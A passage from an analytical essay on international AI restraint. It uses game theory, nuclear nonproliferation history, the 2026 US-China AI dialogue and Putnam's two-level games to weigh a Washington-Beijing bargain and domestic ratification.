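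A common rule also needs someone who can impose it on every developer that matters. Gan's analysis covers only domestic companies, apart from a mention of foreign rivals as a complication in the discussion of open source. A limit that bound three American companies and no Chinese one would leave the Americans in the same position as a company that slows down alone. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' account of his essay, Amodei thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down, and he considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

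## The case for a bargain between Washington and Beijing

Advocates of a bargain between the United States and China start from the fact that these two governments have legal authority over most of the companies at the frontier of AI. They can accept that six or eight companies are too many for voluntary restraint to last, because their proposal requires only one promise between rivals, the one between Washington and Beijing. Each government would police its own developers, so a limit on American companies would come with an equal limit on their Chinese competitors.

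### Turning six companies into two players

Bendor and Mookherjee (1987), in *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action*, studied groups whose members face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that reciprocity can sustain cooperation without any authority if every member sees exactly how each choice affects the group's results. When members are unsure who did what, reciprocity quickly loses its value. A central authority can then help by administering selective incentives, which reward or penalise each member for their own conduct. A hierarchy can combine the two, with members reciprocating inside small units while the centre administers the incentives. This nested form was more stable than reciprocity alone and often secured more cooperation than central control alone.

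Cheikbossian (2009) points out in *The Collective Action Problem* that Bendor and Mookherjee's result brings back Olson's pessimism about large groups, whether members divide the benefit or each enjoy all of it.

Suppose two states have three leading companies each, and all six companies play the public-goods game with r = 1.5. If each government decides for its three companies, each state's companies together earn the following in a round.

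| | Other state's companies restrain | Other state's companies race |
|---|---|---|
| **This state's companies restrain** | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| **This state's companies race** | 5.25 | 3 |

Between two states, the threshold for δ is (5.25 − 4.5) / (5.25 − 3) = 0.33, the same as for two single players, while six independent companies need 0.60. False alarms also do less damage between two states. With a 2% risk of a false alarm per player, as before, restraint lasts about 25 rounds on average between the states and 9 among the companies. These false alarms raise the threshold to 0.35 for the states and 0.68 for the companies.

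Inside each state, a company still gains by cheating. It gets 2.25 if it races while the other five restrain, against 1.5 if it restrains too, so its government must set an expected fine of at least 0.75. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a fine of 1.5 is enough, but if they catch one in ten, the fine must be 7.5, or five rounds' earnings under restraint.

A government also has a motive to tolerate racing by one of its own companies. If one races while the other five companies show restraint, that government's three companies together earn 4.75 instead of 4.5, and the other state's three earn 3.75. Reciprocity between the states therefore has to hold each government responsible for whatever its companies do.

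The gain from nesting also depends on which government handles suspicions about a company. If Washington reacts to every doubt about each of three Chinese companies, and Beijing does the same with three American ones, there are again six players to misread and restraint lasts about 9 rounds. The number of players falls to two only if each government inspects or penalizes its own companies in doubtful cases, and the other government judges whether it did its job.

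A bargain between Washington and Beijing would reverse the arrangement that Bendor and Mookherjee analysed, which had reciprocity inside each unit and a central authority above them. Each government would have authority over its own companies, but the two governments would have to rely on reciprocity with each other because nobody has authority over both. Bendor and Mookherjee's work therefore supports the part of the plan in which governments police companies, while the promise between the governments rests on the ordinary two-player theory.

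Schwartz and Tomz (1997), in *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*, found a mathematical error in the 1987 article's comparison of central control and reciprocity. A central authority can replace members who perform badly, so its group improves over time, and the corrected result is more favourable to central enforcement. Bendor and Mookherjee (1997), in *Comparing Centralized and Decentralized Institutions*, accepted the correction but replied that it affects only groups with perfect monitoring, and that even there central control has no advantage over reciprocity. AI companies cannot monitor one another perfectly, so the original finding in favour of central incentives still holds for groups like theirs.

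### National unity without an agreement

Uniting each state's companies is dangerous if the states have no agreement with each other. In Cheikbossian's model, two groups compete for a prize. Each group's share of the prize depends on its share of the total effort, and its members split their winnings equally, so each member is tempted to let the others do the work.

With three members in each group and no cooperation within either, his formulas give a total effort of one sixth of the prize. If the members of each group cooperate, total effort rises to half the prize. The groups still win equal shares, but each member's net gain falls from about 14% of the prize to about 8%. If effort stands for speed, two united national teams move three times as fast as six loosely connected companies. The model describes lobbying and doesn't include the risk of catastrophe, so it is a poor guide to the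 size of the effect in AI. But a national project on each side would remove the free-riding that slows both.

The case for a bargain therefore depends on the two governments preferring mutual restraint to a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that they should. As in earlier arms races, a state that races may be overtaken by its rival or provoke a war. It may also lose control of the AI it builds. That would hurt both states whichever won the race, so the risk makes winning less valuable. If the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 4 in the original prisoner's dilemma, the threshold for restraint falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

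Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, China may value racing alone at less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. It would then restrain itself as long as the United States did, even if the game were played only once, and only the United States would need the threat of retaliation to hold it to the bargain. But outsiders cannot observe Beijing's payoffs, so Washington would take a large risk by relying on this judgment.

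### A draft agreement with two members at the centre

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work, has described what such a bargain might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

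An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. As many countries as possible would join the agreement, but only a few would have to approve changes, because Scher and colleagues want the rules to be quick to adjust. If each council member had an independent 90% chance of accepting a given change, two members would both accept it 81% of the time, and ten would all accept it 35% of the time.

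The draft would bind both states in four ways.

- **Training:** Both would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that AI chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- **Chips:** Both would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.
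- **Research:** Both would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification. They would check compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and their own intelligence services.
- **Other countries:** Both would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. If a project went ahead anyway, they could turn to diplomacy, then sanctions, and then other means of disrupting it.

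The training limit is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both states would have to forbid runs smaller than those behind models already in use. Research limits are necessary because better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to approve or monitor its training.

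On this view, a bargain can start with just the United States and China because the next developers are further behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both states paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They expect the two powers to use that time to recruit nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where offers fail. These are rough estimates from 2025, and the conclusion depends on how far behind developers in third countries are.

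Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will for such a halt does not exist. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies a halt anyway. A government that puts the probability far lower would not agree to one, even if it trusted China to comply.

They therefore also propose building up in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency. Small steps limit the damage from misplaced trust. If every payoff is divided by ten, a side that restrains itself while the other defects loses a tenth as much, and it learns about its partner before the stakes rise. Restraint still requires the same patience, because scaling every payoff equally leaves the threshold for δ unchanged.

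### What two rivals did about nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to restrain other states while competing almost everywhere. Their main instrument was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on July 1, 1968. Members that already had nuclear weapons promised not to pass them on. All other members promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

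The two superpowers first had to settle a quarrel about allies. Washington had planned a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles that would have included West Germany, and Moscow refused any treaty that allowed this. The United States let the plan lapse in the mid-1960s, and the negotiators could then agree on what states should not transfer. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts in Geneva that left the article on inspections blank, because they had not yet agreed how inspections would apply to Western Europe's nuclear agency. They filled in the article the following January.

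The United States and the Soviet Union also had to make concessions to other countries in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons got a right to civilian nuclear technology, a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith on disarmament, and a first term of 25 years instead of a permanent commitment. The AI infrastructure offered in the draft by Scher and colleagues would serve the same purpose as the right to civilian technology.

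India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the superpowers began meeting in London in 1975 with Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports, which the enlarged group published in 1978. France took part although it had not joined the treaty. This is evidence that rivals can bring other countries into an agreement later, and that the superpowers could not restrict supply alone, since any of the other five could have sold what they withheld.

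The cooperation extended to enforcement. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that Soviet satellites had found a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Pressure from several governments stopped the test, but South Africa went on to build six weapons, which it later dismantled.

China and France did not join the treaty until 1992, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and then tested a weapon. West Germany, a member of the London group, agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology over American objections. Pakistan's enrichment programme used designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts sold by private European companies. Governments that had accepted the supply rules did not always control their own exporters.

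Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen or twenty states might have them by 1975, and nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accounts for only part of this, because American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to build their own.

The precedent is weaker on self-restraint. After 1968 the Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled before it peaked in the 1980s, so Washington and Moscow were mainly stopping others from acquiring what they kept building. With AI, Washington and Beijing would have to restrain themselves first. The closer parallel is the two agreements Washington and Moscow signed in 1972 to limit missile defences and long-range missiles, which each side could check by counting launchers from satellites. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or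 missiles. Tracking chips is an attempt to find something governments can count.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, which led to regular contact on AI but no limit on its development. Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dated May 17, announced a relationship of "strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) used nearly the same phrase and credited the meeting with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks.

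Neither side treated AI as part of the main economic bargain. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations observed that the new Board of Trade seemed to cover only "non-sensitive goods" and left AI and advanced semiconductors "outside the room". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang saw no major breakthrough in science and technology.

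Bessent met Chinese officials again on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during consultations on economics and trade. Euronews published *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) on the same day, September 21.

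Late on September 25, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to the American account, both sides adopted Trump's term "super intelligence". The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune reported that Beijing's own statement of September 26 called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

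In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He warned that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) added that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

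The two presidents met again in Shenzhen, where leaders of Asia-Pacific economies gathered on November 18 and 19. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, or which operations count as major. The understanding extends a commitment that Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

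By December 3 the fourth meeting of the year, due at the G20 summit in Miami, had not yet taken place. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that military officials from the two countries had held talks on crisis communications on November 2 and 3 and on unsafe encounters from November 18 to 20. A memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly because American officials disagreed about it.

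The results are a long way from what Scher and colleagues propose.

| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint body | Executive Council that governs the agreement | Dialogue about risks and benefits |
| Large training runs | Ban above 10²⁴ operations | No agreed limit |
| AI research | Ban on work towards superintelligence | No agreed limit |
| Verification | Inspectors with access to chips | None; a channel for incident alerts |
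| Chip exports | Both powers restrict supply to outsiders | The United States restricts supply to China |

Supporters of the bilateral track can still point to former American officials, who told Chow that the talks offer valuable insight into China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities. Better information makes misreadings rarer. If it cut each state's chance of misreading the other from 2% to 1% a round, restraint in the worked example would last an average of 50 rounds instead of 25.

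Frequent meetings also help reciprocity, because a government that breaks its word has to face the other side again sooner. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the two countries' leaders had never met so often in one year. The governments also deal with each other over much more than AI. Under the Board of Trade, each would identify $30 billion of the other's goods for better tariff treatment, and each could withdraw such favours if the other broke its word. Companies competing in a single market have fewer ways to punish a defector without joining the race.

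Chip exports were a small test of this idea in November. The United States tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including access through data centres abroad, and China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two leaders. But on November 24 the ministry extended its suspension of curbs on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons.

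China thus kept its side of the trade truce and reserved the right to retaliate. In The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China was showing patience because American agencies have "different practices". A forgiving reply like this prevents one dispute from ending all cooperation. But this reply concerned trade, not restraint in AI, and Xi had his own reason to keep relations stable before a party congress in 2027.

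### Delivering the companies

The case assumes that each government can make its own companies keep the promises it gives abroad. Suppose one of the three American companies in the worked example races although Washington has promised to restrain them all. China's companies earn 3.75 a round if they continue to restrain themselves, down from 4.5. They would earn 3 if everyone raced, so Beijing does better to tolerate one runaway company than to end the bargain. But Beijing is also more tempted to race, and the threshold for its restraint rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

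If two American companies race, China's three companies earn a combined 3 by restraining themselves, no more than in an open race. Beijing then has no reason to keep restraining them, however patient it is. A bargain between states with three companies each can therefore survive if one company races, but not if two do. This is true even if the two are on different sides, because the four companies that still restrain themselves earn 1 each, the same as in an open race.

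A runaway American company would also harm Beijing equally whether it had escaped Washington's control or had its quiet approval. China's state broadcaster addressed this problem before the September talks, when it asked the United States to show first that its rules would bind its own companies. The draft by Scher and colleagues also depends on each government's ability to enforce rules at home, since domestic police would help find the chips and each state would have to stop its own researchers.

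## The case that restraint is won or lost in domestic politics

Before a government can make its companies keep a promise, it has to get that promise accepted at home. Those who put domestic politics first argue that most attempts at restraint succeed or fail at this step. Two leaders may both want to slow AI development and still fail because no limit is acceptable to the legislators, ministries and companies on both sides.

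Plans for AI agreements can easily leave this step out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that drafters might rank the conditions for ending an agreement by treating the most important nations as rational actors with numerical beliefs about AI's risks and benefits. Anyone who applied this method to the United States would have to decide whose beliefs to use.

### What can pass at home

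In Putnam's two-level game, negotiators first reach a tentative agreement at the international level (Level I). Each negotiator's constituents then decide separately, at the national level (Level II), whether to ratify it. The levels overlap in practice, because negotiators consult their own side beforehand and drop proposals they expect it to reject.

Ratification in this sense covers any decision at home that an agreement needs in order to work. It may be a vote in the US Senate, but labour unions have also blocked ratification by refusing to cooperate with an austerity programme. Neither side can amend the text without reopening the talks, so the choice at home is between this agreement and none. A country's win-set is all the Level I agreements that would gain enough support in that choice. A deal must lie in both countries' win-sets, and the smaller these are, the less likely they are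 to overlap. Before the Falklands war, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but one side or the other rejected each of them for domestic reasons.

Suppose a scale ranks agreements on AI from 0, no limit on development, to 100, a full pause. In country A, agreements between 0 and 40 can pass. In country B, agreements between 30 and 60 can pass, because its constituents think a limit below 30 is too weak to justify letting in foreign inspectors. A deal is possible anywhere from 30 to 40. Then lobbying by companies in country A shrinks its win-set to 0–25, and no deal is possible even if both leaders would sign at 35. An observer who treated each country as a single player would conclude that one of them preferred to race.

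The size of a win-set depends partly on what constituents expect to happen without a deal. They will accept stricter limits if they expect an uncontrolled race to end in disaster than if they expect it to make their country rich. *The Closing Window* (2026) applies this reasoning to inspections, arguing that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification of AI development today but may do so if they come to believe the alternative is a race to catastrophe.

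Whether division at home shrinks the win-set depends on what people disagree about. Putnam distinguishes issues on which everybody wants the same thing from issues on which people want different things. Arms talks are an example of the first kind, since few people complain that a treaty cuts the enemy's weapons too much. Hawks and doves differ only in how much risk of a breakdown they would accept to get more, so their quarrel makes a deal harder. When constituents want different policies, division does not always have this effect.

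By Putnam's arithmetic, a divided government can sometimes reach a deal more easily than a united one. If 45% of constituents would accept a cap on computing power but not compulsory testing of new models, 45% would accept testing but not a cap, and 10% would accept either, each proposal has 55% support. The government can then sign whichever one the other country prefers. If instead 90% would accept only the cap and 10% would accept either, testing could not pass and the government could offer only the cap.

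A narrow win-set also makes broken promises more likely. Voluntary defection is the cheating of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a government could keep its word but chooses not to. In involuntary defection, a government wants to keep its word but cannot get its own side to go along. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators promised to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato of Japan likewise could not deliver on a promise about textiles that he had made to President Richard Nixon.

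At the Bonn summit of 1978, governments worried more about whether their partners could keep their promises than about whether they would cheat. The agreement contained no safeguards against cheating, and West Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before President Jimmy Carter acted on oil prices. But the negotiators spent much of their time on whether Carter could deliver what he promised.

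### Why weakness at home can help a negotiator

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator who plainly cannot make concessions has an advantage over one who can, an idea now known as Schelling's conjecture. During the talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. In the scale example, if country A's negotiator can show that the legislature will reject anything above 33, the range of possible deals shrinks from 30–40 to 30–33, all close to what country A's hawks want.

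This tactic raises the risk of having no deal. Suppose country A's negotiator does not know the weakest limit country B would accept, but thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 40. If A can ratify any limit up to 40, a deal is always possible. If A's ceiling is 33, the chance that a deal is possible falls to 65%, and if it is 25, the chance is only 25%. A negotiator who stirs up opinion at home to look unyielding may also find it hard to calm when it is time to compromise.

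Putnam illustrates the conjecture with a bargain in which each side's gain is the other's loss, such as the rent for a canal. A limit on AI that binds both countries is only partly like this. If country A's leader wants the limit for safety, lowering it from 38 to 31 makes country A less safe too. Tied hands are more useful on questions that divide the two sides, such as who admits inspectors first or how many chips one country may sell to the other. A leader who uses hostile legislators to win those points has to hope that they will still ratify the limit.

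### How a foreign promise can win over a company

Foreign governments can also widen the win-set. Putnam describes a policy that most constituents oppose but some would accept in return for something their own government cannot provide alone. In 1978, for example, some Americans who opposed higher oil prices would accept them in return for more jobs in export industries, which faster growth in West Germany and Japan could create. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. It adds an option that domestic politics could not produce, without changing anyone's preferences.

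A limit on foreign AI companies is an option of this kind, since no legislature can impose one on another country's developers. Take a company facing a limit on its research. Let c be what the limit costs it in lost business, and L the further loss if foreign rivals carry on and overtake it. Let s be the value it puts on the safety that slower development brings, and q its confidence, between 0 and 1, that foreign rivals will obey the same limit. Some companies also expect to pull ahead of everyone if the race continues, and G is what they would give up by stopping. The company's net gain from the limit is

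s − c − G − (1 − q)L.

With s = 4, c = 2 and L = 6, the results are as follows.

| | Limit at home only (q = 0) | Common limit, q = 0.5 | Common limit, q = 0.8 | Common limit, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company that does not expect to pull ahead (G = 0)** | −4 | −1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| **Company that expects to pull ahead (G = 3)** | −7 | −4 | −2.2 | −1 |

The company that does not expect to pull ahead opposes a limit that applies only at home, but supports one that also applies abroad if it is more than two-thirds confident of foreign compliance. If a foreign breach also halved the safety benefit, it would need to be more than three-quarters confident. The company that expects to pull ahead opposes every version, even one with perfect inspections. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why verification matters in domestic politics as well as for trust between states.

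Foreign inspections could therefore revive the failed talks in the scale example. If country B admits inspectors to its data centres, some of country A's companies stop lobbying against the deal, and A's win-set widens from 0–25 to 0–38. Country B's constituents may want something in return for the intrusion, such as a stricter limit, which would raise their minimum from 30 to 33. Deals between 33 and 38 would then be possible.

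Manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, changed sides in much this way. American producers resisted further national controls in the early 1980s, which would have helped their foreign competitors. In September 1986 their trade association and then DuPont, the largest producer, backed an international limit, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. The producers also feared that the US government would otherwise regulate only American companies, and DuPont hoped to sell substitutes. AI companies have less reason to fear a strict national limit while the White House opposes one, and they have no obvious substitute to sell.

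Companies are therefore most likely to lobby for an agreement when they take the danger seriously, expect strict rules at home anyway, can see that foreign rivals obey, and can earn money from existing models while research slows. They are most likely to lobby against it when they expect to win the race or have invested in computing power that will pay for itself only if AI advances quickly.

So far, companies have mostly used the foreign rival to argue against rules at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a submission in which OpenAI argued that state-level regulation could harm American competitiveness and national security. Google similarly asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models.

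If competition with China really is the obstacle, these companies should welcome a limit that also binds Chinese developers. But a company risks little by offering to accept such a limit if it expects Beijing to refuse. Willingness to open its own data centres to Chinese or international inspectors would be a better sign of sincerity, because the company would be giving something up.

Lobbying also tends to favour opponents of a limit. A limit would hurt a few companies badly and benefit everyone else a little at a time, and Putnam expects the people with most at stake to have special influence over ratification. *The Closing Window* predicts that AI companies will gain political and economic power and will still be led by people who believe in the benefits of advanced AI. Those companies might also use AI to shape public opinion. The paper cites one documented case in which an AI company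 apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. One case is weak evidence about the industry, but if the general prediction is right, win-sets will shrink as AI improves, and a limit that could pass today might fail in a few years.

### What repetition adds

A repeated game has the same players in every round, but governments change, and an agreement has to survive each change. Over twenty years, the halt that Scher and colleagues propose would have to survive five US presidential elections. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, it would have a 33% chance of surviving all five. Opponents would have to win only once, because a few years of open racing could make the old limit pointless.

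Elections also affect which agreements leaders will sign before a vote. According to *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), hawks have more leverage than doves when an agreement is renegotiated after an election, because they can credibly threaten to walk away. If voters judge candidates by what they expect from them in future, this advantage can lead a hawkish leader to turn down deals that would benefit both countries. In extreme cases, the hawk accepts worse terms than a dove would have got.

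Rival governments have a stake in each other's domestic politics. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that rivals concede more to a dovish government with a hawkish opposition, because they would rather keep dealing with doves, and reports evidence in support. In AI, this would mean that Beijing should offer the most to an American president who favours pacing and might lose office to someone who does not. Chinese leaders would first have to judge how American voters would respond to the deal, and foreign governments are poor at this. In 1978, for example, most American officials misread Chancellor Schmidt's domestic political strategy.

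Companies often outlast the governments that regulate them. A company that expects the next government to lift a limit can keep its researchers and chips together until then and support politicians who promise repeal. If repeal is worth ten times what a lobbying campaign costs, the campaign is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of repeal by more than ten percentage points, and the company can try again at the next election. But companies that have organised their business around a limit may come to defend it, particularly if it holds back their competitors.

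The other government has to interpret each breach without seeing what caused it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington never meant to keep an agreement. It expects an American company to visibly break the limit in 90% of years if Washington is cheating, and in 20% of years if Washington is sincere but has weak control over its companies. After one breach, Beijing should raise its estimate of bad faith from 20% to 53%. If Beijing believed instead that a sincere Washington would let a breach through in only 2% of years, its estimate should rise to 92%. The same breach therefore does much more damage to the credibility of a government with a reputation for strong control.

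Reciprocity therefore works badly against involuntary defection. Retaliation deters a government that can choose whether to defect, but one that has lost a vote or failed to stop a company cannot respond by choosing differently. Retaliation may also weaken the people in that country who argued for restraint. In the scale example, country A might answer a breach by one of country B's companies with a burst of racing. If that raised the lowest limit B's constituents would accept from 30 to 42, no deal could pass in country A any longer, even after B had punished the company.

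Tit for tat also assumes that both players can return to cooperation in the next round. A government that has left an agreement may need to ratify it again. If each return had a 70% chance of approval at home, the agreement would have a 34% chance of surviving three rounds of retaliation.

Excusing every breach is no better, because a government that cheats can blame its legislature or its companies. If the other side believes false excuses half the time and keeps cooperating, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation in the original prisoner's dilemma rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Putnam notes that a government's reputation limits such pretences to some extent, but he leaves open how much that reputation belongs to the country and how much to its negotiator.

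His advice on trade disputes suggests a compromise between retaliating and forgiving. Retaliation should fall on undecided constituents, since committed supporters and opponents will not change sides. In AI, a government might shut the offending company out of its market while leaving the limit in place. This would punish a player that had a choice and give companies with no strong view of the agreement a reason to want it enforced.

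### How well the theory has done

Putnam described the two-level game as a metaphor that might one day become a theory. With Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson he edited *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), whose case studies include American human rights policy towards Argentina and Guatemala, trade disputes with Japan and Brazil, and loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The cases showed domestic and international bargaining influencing each other in many settings, but they gave less support to Schelling's conjecture. Evans concluded that leaders seldom tied their own hands deliberately, and seldom gained much when they did. The editors did not choose the cases at random, so the collection shows how the mechanism can work but not how often it does.

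Helen Milner's *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997) turned Putnam's metaphor into a formal model and compared it with cases such as the North American Free Trade Agreement. Milner found that division between a country's executive and legislature generally makes international cooperation less likely, a more pessimistic conclusion than Putnam drew from Bonn. She also argued that interest groups can help, because their endorsement can persuade legislators who know less about an agreement than the executive does. Few legislators can judge a limit on AI training for themselves, so the companies' views might influence them heavily.

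Later models narrowed Schelling's conjecture. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* considers talks in which both negotiators face constraints at home. If one faces a high constraint and the other a low or medium one, the more constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither faced any. The opposite can happen when the negotiators lack full information. The political scientist Macartan Humphreys found that negotiators benefit from unity at home on issues where they agree with each other, and from division at home on issues where they disagree. If Washington and Beijing agreed on the need for a limit but not on inspections, each negotiator would want a public united behind the limit but divided over inspections.

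Trade negotiations provide some evidence for the conjecture. *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* attributes European negotiators' frequent successes against the United States to the bargaining power they draw from the European Union's institutions. In its example, the farm talks of 1986 to 1993, European governments had to approve any change to their common farm policy unanimously, so their negotiators could truthfully say that they had little room to make concessions. Trade talks recur often and their results are fairly easy to measure, advantages that a first agreement on AI would lack.

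The theory's greatest weakness is that it predicts little in advance. When a negotiator has a narrow win-set, the theory can explain either good terms, through Schelling's conjecture, or the collapse of the talks. Observers usually learn the limits of a win-set only after someone has rejected a deal. *Analysis of International Negotiations*, which draws on Argentina's talks at the World Trade Organization and with the IMF, criticises the framework as too schematic and some of its assumptions as unrealistic. Putnam did propose a test that the theory could fail. Governments that think in two levels should aim their threats and concessions at undecided groups in the other country, while those that think of each other as single players should look only at total costs and benefits.

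### Who has to agree in Washington and Beijing

In the United States, 34 senators can block a treaty. A president can avoid them by making the agreement on executive authority, but the next president could then drop it just as easily. Congress would also control the money for inspections and could pass laws that contradict the agreement. State governments take no part in the talks, yet they regulate AI companies within their borders. A single national rule that overrode their laws would please OpenAI and Google, so a White House might offer it to companies in exchange for accepting an international limit, but that offer would turn many state governments against the deal.

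The president can also block an agreement. In 1919 perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate favoured the Treaty of Versailles with reservations, which Britain and France would have accepted. President Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations, and the Senate never ratified the treaty. Putnam adds that leaders avoid agreements that would lose them the support of the coalition that put them in power. Support for pacing among AI executives and their employees may therefore not be enough while the president campaigns on American leadership in AI.

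Existing controls increase the number of officials who can block cooperation. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out that American limits on exports and investment, reviews of foreign purchases and China's own restrictions mean that joint research between the two countries needs approval at several levels, which is predictably refused. The paper is about research partnerships, not limits on development, but officials who would refuse a shared laboratory might also object to a shared inspection system.

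China has no comparable public vote, and the theory fits one-party states less well. Putnam allowed for ratification outside democracies, as in 1930, when the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. He also expected a leadership independent of domestic pressure to have a large win-set and to be less convincing when it claims that its hands are tied. But outsiders cannot easily see who in Beijing must agree to a deal, so they have little chance of estimating China's win-set before the deal succeeds or fails.

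The Communist Party's leaders have the final say, but they rely on organisations with different interests. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates public AI services, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry, and the Commerce Ministry handles chip disputes. Security agencies would have to tolerate any foreign inspectors. Local governments compete to attract AI companies and subsidise their computing power, so a local official may have good reason to overlook a data centre that breaks a national limit, much as some officials once protected steel mills that Beijing wanted closed. Chinese companies that win users by publishing their models would lose more from a ban on open-weight releases than from a cap on the largest training runs. If such a company or official broke an agreement against Beijing's wishes, few people in Washington would believe that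 Beijing had not approved it.

Some domestic groups share a goal with the rival government. American chipmakers want to sell more to China, and Beijing wants the export controls lifted, so a deal that traded chip sales for inspections would have supporters in both countries. It would also have opponents in both, including American security officials who regard the controls as their country's main advantage.

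Open pressure from a rival is more likely to backfire than pressure from an ally, as Putnam warned. If Beijing publicly praised American advocates of pacing, their opponents could accuse them of serving China. Chinese officials who favour restraint would face the same problem if Washington praised them.

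## The case that third countries must be part of any bargain

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, got it accepted at home and made their companies obey it, about 190 other countries would still have promised nothing. All of them would be safer because the two largest developers had slowed down, yet any of them could keep developing AI. Advocates of a wider bargain think this would eventually undo a deal between the two powers. Their case draws on a theory economists developed for cross-border pollution.

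### Why most countries stay outside

No world government exists to enforce a treaty on pollution or AI. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that have to hold without such enforcement. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving it and no outsider gains by joining it.

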